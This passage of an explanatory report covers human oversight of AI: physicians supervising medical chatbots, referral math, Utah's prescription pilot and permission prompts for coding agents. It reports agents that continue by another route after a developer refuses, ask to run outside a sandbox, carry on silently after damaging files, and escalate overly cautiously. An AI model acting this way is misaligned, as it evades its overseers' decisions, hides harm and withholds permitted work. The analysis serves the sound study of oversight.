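The saving also doesn't account for the 4 cases in 60 that physicians sent back. If each of these needed a full consultation afterwards, the average time would rise from 60% of a consultation to about 67%. The saving would then fall from 40% to about 33%, which is still a lot of time for a busy clinic.

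The saving could grow if g-AMIE wrote shorter notes. Its notes took slightly longer to review than the human ones, probably because they were longer, and physicians described the editing as mentally demanding. They wanted the patient's history in bullet points instead of one large paragraph. Unnecessary sentences in a draft reduce reviewer capacity, the number of cases a person can check before the quality of checking falls.

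### Watching a live conversation

Requiring approval before release is awkward in a conversation, because every reply would have to wait for a reviewer. Vedadi and colleagues describe how the French health company Alan supervises its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The time limit suggests that patients see replies immediately. If so, a wrong answer could go uncorrected for 15 minutes.

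In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (first published March 2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues supervised AMIE more closely when they gave it to real patients. One hundred adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible, as topics to raise with their doctor. No one approved its messages before patients saw them, so a mistake would reach the patient immediately.

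Seven internal medicine physicians shared the job of supervisor. One of them watched each chat live, through a video call in which the patient shared their screen, with the supervisor's own camera and microphone off. The supervisor was to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- There was immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction caused the patient significant emotional distress.
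- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to end the session.

Immediately after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. This debrief reduces one weakness of the power to stop, because a supervisor who misses the moment to interrupt can still correct a mistake before the patient acts on it. The clinic's staff also paused the study after the first ten patients to read the transcripts and check that the supervision was working, and they made no changes.

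The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

The Lancet later published the study, and press reports of that version give higher numbers. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers flagged one hallucination, or invented statement, and gave clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future for AI in healthcare* says supervisors added missing clinical information in those five conversations. Neither article explains why the count rose. If these were six different conversations, a physician had to add or correct something in about one chat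 in 16, although no chat was stopped.

### What zero stops in 100 supports

Zero stops in 100 conversations gives 95% confidence that supervisors would stop fewer than about 3% of similar conversations. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a rate just under that limit would have meant about 43 stops if every patient had used AMIE. The evidence for each version of the system is weaker, because the researchers switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations to address delays. Having only 50 conversations with zero stops raises the limit to about 6%.

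Conversations "similar" to these are also fairly safe. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. The researchers also left out of the 100 two more patients who turned out to have one of these excluded concerns after starting a chat, although their appointment records gave a different reason for the visit. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits. No patient needed emergency care, so the study doesn't show how AMIE would have handled a real patient who did.

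Even within these limits, the 3% applies to stops, which happen only when a conversation is dangerous and the supervisor notices. If supervisors notice only half of all dangerous conversations, the limit on dangerous conversations is about 6%. We can't estimate the true share from this study because it included no known dangers to test the supervisors on. If all 100 conversations were safe, an inattentive supervisor would have produced the same record as an excellent one.

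This makes the number of stops a poor measure of safety by itself. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* says the clinic study aimed to demonstrate safety with measures such as how often the supervisor interrupted. That number can fall because the system got safer or because supervisors got bored. The three remarks in the first account suggest that these supervisors were paying attention at least some of the time. A direct test would have actors play patients whose conversations turn dangerous, without telling the supervisors which patients were actors. If supervisors stopped all of 30 such conversations, we could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of dangers of that kind.

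The supervisors were also not expected to catch every wrong answer. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the eventual diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases that the researchers could follow up, and none of those 10 conversations met a criterion for stopping. The supervisors were hardly at fault, since they had no physical examination findings and the researchers established the diagnoses from eight weeks of later records. But a patient can still be misinformed by a conversation that nobody had reason to stop.

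In another case, the problem was a diagnosis that AMIE did mention. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician considered a conversation somewhat harmful because the word "lymphoma" on the list might have frightened the patient. Stopping the chat wouldn't have helped, because the patient had already read the word. A physician reviewing the list before the patient saw it could have deleted the word.

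Live supervision of this kind takes a physician's attention for the whole chat and the debrief, so it saves no medical time. It also limits who can take part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen. Roughly 7% of those who enrolled dropped out because of device problems. One supervisor could watch several chats at once, but would probably notice less in each. A larger randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

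### One check at the end or several along the way

A reviewer who sees only the finished product may be too late to repair it. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them, but if g-AMIE skipped an important one, editing can't supply the patient's answer. The overseeing physician has to notice the gap and go back to the patient. A check halfway through the interview could have prompted the question while the patient was still there.

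*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, a study by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues for the ISPOR Europe 2026 conference on health economics, compared different positions for such checks in AI-assisted reviews of the evidence on cancer treatments. Health systems use reviews of this kind to decide what to pay for. Experts assessed 100 intermediate outputs from 10 scenarios, covering every stage from framing the question to checking the citations, and judged 60 correct and 40 wrong. The study mentions no planted errors, so these were apparently the system's own mistakes.

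| Where experts check | Errors left | Serious ("material") errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint only | 14 | 0 |
| Each critical stage | 0 | 0 |

The table is weaker evidence for checking at every stage than it looks, because no reviewer actually worked at these checkpoints. The researchers decided in advance which types of error each checkpoint could reasonably catch, then counted the errors that would remain. The zero in the last row therefore means only that they assumed every type of error had a checkpoint able to catch it. Tired reviewers with a deadline might have missed some of the 40. The 40 also include only errors that experts had recognised. All six authors work for Evalueserve, a research and analytics company.

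The reasoning behind the assumptions is still sensible. If the system compares a new drug with the wrong existing treatment, the mistake affects every later step, and the final report may still look consistent. An expert can catch the mistake much more easily by checking the choice of comparison early. For a safety-critical objective, however, serious errors matter most, and the single final check already removed 13 of 14. The additional checkpoints mainly removed lesser errors.

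Extra checks help less when reviewers miss the same errors. If each check independently catches 60% of errors, 100 errors become 40 after one check, 16 after two and about 6 after three. If instead no reviewer can catch 20 of the 100, and each check independently catches three-quarters of the rest, one check still leaves 40, but two leave 25, three leave about 21, and no number of further checks gets below 20. Extra checks also stop more good outputs. If each check wrongly stops 5% of them, three independent checks stop about 14%. Reviewers may also have less time for each check. If a clinic has only 30 minutes of expert time per case, three checks get an average of ten minutes each.

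A second check is therefore most useful when the person making it has different information. At the Boston clinic, patients later saw a doctor who had not supervised the chat and who could take a fresh history, examine them and open the medical record. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Doctors who hadn't read these documents couldn't correct mistakes in them, but were also less likely to repeat those mistakes.

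## Deciding which cases a person reviews

Live supervision like the Boston clinic's can't save physicians' time. To do that, a clinic has to let some of the model's work through unreviewed, so it needs a referral rule to choose which cases the model sends to a person. Researchers also call referral "deferral" or "escalation".

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a model proposes to renew a patient's prescription. Let p be the probability that the renewal would cause serious harm, and L the loss if it does. A reviewer would catch the problem with probability d, and her review costs c, which includes her time, the delay to the patient and the chance that she spoils a good decision. The expected losses are:

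without review: p × L

with review: p × (1 − d) × L + c

Review is worthwhile when it lowers the expected loss, which simplifies to:

refer when p × d × L > c

Suppose a review costs $10, a serious injury counts as a loss (L) of $50,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of problems. The threshold for p is then 10 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1 in 4,000. Any figure for L is open to dispute, but a clinic that sets a threshold has implicitly chosen one. The table applies the rule to three invented requests.

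| Request | p | d | Value of a review (p × d × L) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug, stable patient | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 | $2 | Release |
| Blood thinner, patient has started a painkiller that increases bleeding | 1 in 200 | 0.8 | $200 | Refer |
| Diuretic, no recent blood test on file | 1 in 200 | 0.02 | $5 | Release |

The third answer is clearly wrong. The renewal is as dangerous as the second one, with an expected loss of $250, but the reviewer can rarely spot the problem because the evidence would come from a blood test that nobody has done. The rule compares only review and release, so it leaves out the option of withholding the renewal until the patient has had the test. If the test and the delay cost less than about $250, the clinic should insist on the test. When d is low, it is usually better to get the reviewer more useful evidence than to skip the review.

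### How the rule goes wrong

The rule requires p to be calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 of the cases given a probability of 1% is harmful. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000 but the model puts it at 1 in 10,000. With the same costs, a review looks worth $4 but is worth $40, so the system releases a case that it should have referred. These errors are hard to discover because nobody reviews the released cases. They are also hard to rule out in advance, because it takes about 12,000 harmless cases in a row, by the rule of three, to show that cases scored at 1 in 4,000 are no more dangerous than that.

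The reviewer's detection rate d also depends on how much she has to read. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive in a day, of which 100 each have a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful and 900 each have a 1 in 2,000 chance. If she catches 80% of problems when fresh, under the rule she reviews all 1,000, because even the safer cases exceed the 1 in 4,000 threshold. But if reading 1,000 cases reduces her detection rate to 30%, she catches an average of 0.44 harmful cases a day, just over half the 0.8 she would have caught by reading only the riskiest 100.

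Setting d to 0.3 doesn't solve the problem. The threshold rises to 1 in 1,500, so the rule stops sending the 900 safer cases to the reviewer. The reviewer's performance then recovers, and the rule sends all 900 again. The clinic has to choose the whole day's workload at once, because each extra case makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the others.

If a clinic can review only 100 cases a day, it should rank each day's cases by p × d × L and refer the top 100, which has the same effect as raising c until only 100 cases qualify. With several reviewers, it also matters who gets which case. Suppose a heart-drug case and a skin-drug case need review, and two physicians each have time for one. One physician catches 90% of errors with heart drugs and 80% with skin drugs, while her colleague catches 30% and 70%. She is better at both, but the clinic should give her the heart case and her colleague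 the skin case. If the skin case arrives first and goes to her because she is better at it, the heart case goes to a colleague who misses 70% of errors with heart drugs.

### Learning where the expert is weak

The simplest automatic referral system sends a person the cases on which the model is least confident. This works if the person is equally good at every kind of case, but can backfire otherwise.

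Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays are of chests and half are of hands, and the reviewer is a chest specialist with time to read half of all the X-rays. The model reads 70% of the chest X-rays and 60% of the hand X-rays correctly, while the specialist reads 95% of the chest X-rays and 55% of the hand X-rays correctly.

| Which X-rays the specialist reads | Correct overall |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
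| Hands, where the model is less confident | 62.5% |
| Chests, where she improves on the model most | 77.5% |

Referral by the model's confidence gives a worse result than having no specialist at all.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, addressed this problem by training the model and the referral rule together, a method they called learning to defer. The loss for each case is:

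loss = (1 − s) × loss from the model's answer + s × loss from the expert's answer

Here, s is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. Training lowers the loss of the whole system, so the model can perform worse on cases that the expert handles well in order to perform better on the others. In tests on data about reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision-makers, this training improved the system's accuracy or fairness even when the decision-makers were biased or inconsistent.

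Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made "refer" an additional answer that a classifier can choose. Their basic loss is:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer) − e × ln(probability of "refer")

The value of e is 1 if the expert got that training case right and 0 if not. Training therefore makes the model more likely to refer cases where the expert tends to be right and to solve cases itself where she tends to be wrong. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this gives the most accurate possible rule, which is to refer a case when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

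Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the method's estimates of how often the expert is right can still be badly calibrated. A more basic problem in safety-critical work is that the training data may contain almost no evidence of how the expert handles rare, dangerous cases. If she has rarely seen a fatal drug interaction, for example, the rule has to use her performance on ordinary cases to estimate whether she would recognise one.

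### Fatigue and limited capacity

Both of these methods treat every mistake as equally bad by default, and neither keeps track of how much the expert has already read. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does account for these things, called DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints". It first estimates each expert's chance of making a mistake on each case. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimising total errors, weighted by their seriousness, without exceeding any expert's limit. This avoids the mistake with the heart and skin drugs. DeCCaF also needs only one expert's verdict per training case, whereas earlier methods needed every expert's.

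Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. The simulated analysts had fixed workload limits, but reading more cases did not make them less accurate.

FALCON, from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, models the expert's accuracy as dependent on workload. Its referral decision uses both the case and the number of cases the expert has already handled, so it can send a borderline case to a fresh reviewer but not to a tired one. A self-adjusting penalty, like the one in Safe RLHF, keeps the total number of referrals within a limit. The fatigue curves are assumed, so a hospital would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy declines, for example by inserting known errors into their work at different times of day.

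### Why stated confidence is a poor trigger

A classifier that chooses among ten diagnoses gives each one a probability. The probability that a generative model gives its words is not the probability that they are true. "Take 5 ml" and "The dose is one teaspoon" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them, so a correct answer can look unlikely just because it can be worded in many ways.

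Developers can ask the model to state its confidence instead, but training does little to reward accuracy in those statements. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual way of scoring tests. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, a model maximises its score by always guessing. They suggest announcing a confidence target t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

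More capable models are not necessarily better at declining to answer when they should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models questions that had no good answer, for instance because information was missing or the premise was false. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning made the models 24% worse at this, on average. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should test the one it plans to use.

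Even an honest statement of confidence is usually too coarse for deciding which cases a person should review. The threshold in the prescription example is 99.975% confidence that a renewal is safe, and stated confidences like "95%" or "99%" don't separate the cases just above that threshold from those just below it.

A trigger can be useful without being a true probability, provided it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The hospital can test this by running the trigger on past cases with known outcomes and counting how many of the harmful ones it would have referred. If it refers 20% of all cases and 60% of the harmful ones, it catches three times as many harmful cases as random referral at the same rate would, but misses 40% of them. Fixed triggers, such as "the patient takes a blood thinner" or "the records conflict", are cruder but don't depend on the model's confidence in its own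 output.

### Random samples of the unreferred cases

Whatever the trigger, someone has to check some of the cases it doesn't refer. Otherwise the hospital learns about missed hazards only when patients are harmed. The sample has to be random, because picking suspicious-looking cases would again leave out the ones that look harmless.

The review rate need not be the same for all cases. Suppose a clinic releases 10,000 renewals a month, 1,000 of them for higher-risk drugs, and can review 500. A flat 5% sample would include only about 50 of the higher-risk renewals, and finding no errors in those would leave an upper limit of about 6% on their error rate. If the clinic instead reviews 320 of the higher-risk renewals and 180 of the others, and again finds no errors, the limit falls to about 0.9% for the higher-risk group but rises from about 0.7% to 1.7% for the others.

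To estimate the total number of errors, the clinic divides the number found in each group by the share of the group it reviewed, then adds the results. If reviewers find four errors in the higher-risk sample and one in the lower-risk sample, the estimate is 4 / 0.32 + 1 / 0.02, or about 63. The single error in the lower-risk sample accounts for 50 of these, so the estimate is very uncertain.

### Utah's prescription pilot

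The company Doctronic is testing referral and sampling on real patients in Utah. Its AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state has temporarily waived the rules that would forbid this.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", sets out the conditions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares this information with Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health, and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It must escalate if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient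 may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement withdraws the physicians' review in three stages:

| Stage | Cases reviewed | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
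| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The first stage covers the first 250 patients, according to the signed agreement, which refers to that number twice and sets no quota for any class of medication. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 prescriptions in each would have meant at least 2,250 reviews before release.

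The sources also conflict on the second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every decision in that stage. Nothing the state has published indicates that it has changed this requirement.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results for the first five months, all from stage one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

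Two figures have been reported for how often physicians agreed with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%. Both are correct, but they measure different things. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician to read the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician read the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

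The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second physician read only the cases the first had disputed, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. A second physician who also reread the approved cases would probably have questioned some of them too.

Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| System's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
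| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals that the first physician questioned matter most for stage two, when renewals like these would go to the pharmacy before any physician had read them. Most were probably harmless. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. After about three months, the state reported that no serious safety incident had come to its attention, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's programme page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

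Both the ratings and the reviewing physicians came from the company. The company benefits if the system needs less supervision, so its physicians are not ideal judges of whether it does. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, also reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Testing that claim properly would require two physicians to read the same random cases without seeing each other's verdicts.

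The 87 overly cautious escalations could also lead to a riskier system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. Every thousand requests produce dozens of examples of excessive caution, but perhaps no example of a renewal that would have seriously injured someone. A developer who tunes the system on this evidence will tend to make it less cautious. The state is less eager for that change, and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

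### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They also disputed that renewals are routine, since a physician should use each one to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who skip this check could spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

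The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that the system would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to stage two. This is a reasonable answer for stage one, but the board was worried about a system that renews prescriptions by itself, and the pilot is designed to remove physician approval, the main safeguard the state cited.

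Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. It notes that physicians in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some patients the alternative to the AI system may be no medicine. These are good reasons not to compare the system with an ideal physician.

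However, the same memorandum supports the critics on an important point. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. This missing information matters most for chronic illnesses, which are what the pilot covers. A physician who reviews a renewal using only what the AI has gathered also lacks it, like the reviewer of the diuretic in the earlier example. The 91% agreement therefore can't reveal errors that only the missing records would show.

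The state considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these and record why patients decline. It argued mainly that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the memorandum, which proposes requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list, three that reduce clotting and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

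The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and sending patients on clotting drugs to a physician if they report any sign of bleeding. These referral rules are based on the size of L and don't require the system to estimate a probability. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs. Reviewing cases one at a time might never have revealed the problem with flecainide, because stage one had 250 patients and about 190 drugs, so it may not have included anyone taking flecainide.

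### What 250 patients can establish

If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the physicians find no serious error, then by the rule of three we could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. But the hazard lies in the renewals that the system recommends. At the reported rate of 72%, it would recommend only 180, which raises the limit to about 1.7%. If the physicians notice only half of all serious errors, the limit rises to about 3.3%. For a drug class with 25 patients, the limit is 11% even if the reviewers catch every serious error.

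If one renewal in 10,000 would seriously injure a patient, the chance that at least one such renewal occurs is about 2.5% among the first 250 and about 12% among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages. Stage one can therefore reveal common faults, such as misread labels or questions that patients don't understand, but it provides almost no evidence about rare injuries.

Stage three would take a long time to provide the missing evidence. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and physicians reviewed 10% of them, they would have to find no serious errors for 30 months to support a claim that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 has one. If the true rate were one in 10,000, about one patient a month would receive a dangerous renewal. Physicians would review that renewal only one time in ten, and the review might still come too late to protect the patient.

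Physicians may not need to review every renewal forever. A physician who approves hundreds of routine renewals a day may not catch a one-in-10,000 error either, and for the safest drugs the review may not be worthwhile. But the decision to withdraw review should rest on the drugs' known risks and on tests with planted errors, because 250 patients without an error are too few to justify it. The agreement also names benchmarks for each stage, such as how often the system agrees with physicians, but doesn't give the values the system must reach. Setting those values in advance would make it harder to explain away a disappointing result, especially if the agreement also specified which findings would require physicians to resume reviewing renewals before release.

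The pilot was still in stage one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after the launch. Utah has also approved similar plans for other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, whose system chooses among eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% a month. A clean record from 100 patients is even weaker evidence than one from 250, but the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so L is much smaller than for a blood thinner. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions much as Doctronic does, but it needs written approval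 from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

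## Approving the actions of software agents

A physician who reviews a drafted prescription renewal can read exactly what she is approving, but a developer who supervises a coding agent mostly approves commands, and the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. Some commands can't be undone, such as one that deletes the only copy of a folder or sends a password to a stranger's server. A single task can also produce dozens of approval requests while the developer is trying to do other work.

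These requests, called permission prompts, are nevertheless standard. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked the user to approve actions while the agent was running.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent decides that the test data are out of date, writes a script called reset.py that deletes the files in the data folder and creates new ones, and proposes the command "python3 reset.py". It hasn't checked whether the data folder is an ordinary folder. In fact it is a link to a shared drive, where the developer's colleagues keep the only copy of a year's measurements.

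The harness, the program that carries out the agent's commands, first compares the command with a list of deny rules. The developer has forbidden "rm", the usual command for deleting files. That rule doesn't match a command that starts with "python3", even though the script also deletes files.

The allow rules apply next. If the developer previously clicked "don't ask again" for Python commands, the script may run without her seeing the request. We'll assume she didn't.

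The harness may then run the command in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the command can reach. Here the sandbox lets the script change files in the project but not on the shared drive, so the deletion fails. The agent asks to rerun the command without the sandbox.

The developer sees a prompt only now. It shows "python3 reset.py" and perhaps a line explaining that the script needs wider access to refresh the test data. The sandbox has just prevented a disaster, and approving the request would switch it off. To refuse for the right reason, she would have to open the script and remember where the data folder leads.

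These steps vary by product. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes an "on-request" setting that works much like the example. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under "never" it doesn't ask at all. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

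Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe a developer who refused several of Codex's requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one command and ruling out a whole approach.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

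Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). So most of these users had arranged not to get a prompt, rather than misreading one. Zhong and colleagues think people do this because prompts are frequent and uninformative. That is plausible, though some users may simply want the agent to work faster.

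Where the reports contained enough information to tell, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of code, usually can't restore anything. The agents were little help in discovering the damage, and in 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

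These percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage or how often an approval prompt prevents it. A developer who reads the prompt and refuses the action has no damage to report.

### How closely developers look

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at requests they didn't expect (64%). 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights.

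Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to grant an agent read-only access. This is reasonable, but whether an action changes a file is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it. A developer can restore an overwritten file from a backup but can't undo the leak of a password that the agent has read.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Of the 105 developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance.

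The 61% is less worrying than it sounds, because the survey asked about seven kinds of action, some of which may not need close review. It is more worrying that developers reported less care where failure could do more harm. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed were more likely than others to report approving actions without close review, for six of the seven kinds. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also less careful than those who didn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts.

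Both surveys rely on self-reports, while company records show what users do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier company figure was 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

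The 17% figure is a very low starting point, although an engineer guarding her company's database would probably do better, since the testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The decline may also be partly a selection effect, because the people who click fastest may be the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

### How more requests could reduce safety

A developer who gets too many requests may let more danger through, like the clinic reviewer who catches fewer harmful renewals when she has to read all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect for coding agents. An automatic screen scores the risk of each action, allows the low-scoring ones and refers the others to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, the capacity, and then gets worse:

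chance of catching a dangerous action = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions at first, 60% of them by the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the effect on a set of 125 actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the system refers everything |
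|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, referring every action is more dangerous than referring about two-thirds of them. The safest share is still high because the automatic screen did badly on this set, which Turan had weighted towards hard examples. A better screen would make it safe to refer fewer.

The simulation tested no real people, and its result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. One person's labels determine which of the 125 actions count as dangerous. To estimate how far reviewers would disagree about those labels, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, which agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

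The assumed curve may also overestimate how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. Turan's exhausted reviewer catches 20% of them, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh. If real developers start that low, sending them fewer requests won't be enough, and each request will also have to give them more information.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Commands that stay within a sandbox's limits may not need approval, which saves the user's attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. But a sandbox doesn't check the quality of an agent's work, and the agent can still wreck any file inside it. Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox push some users to turn the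 sandbox off.

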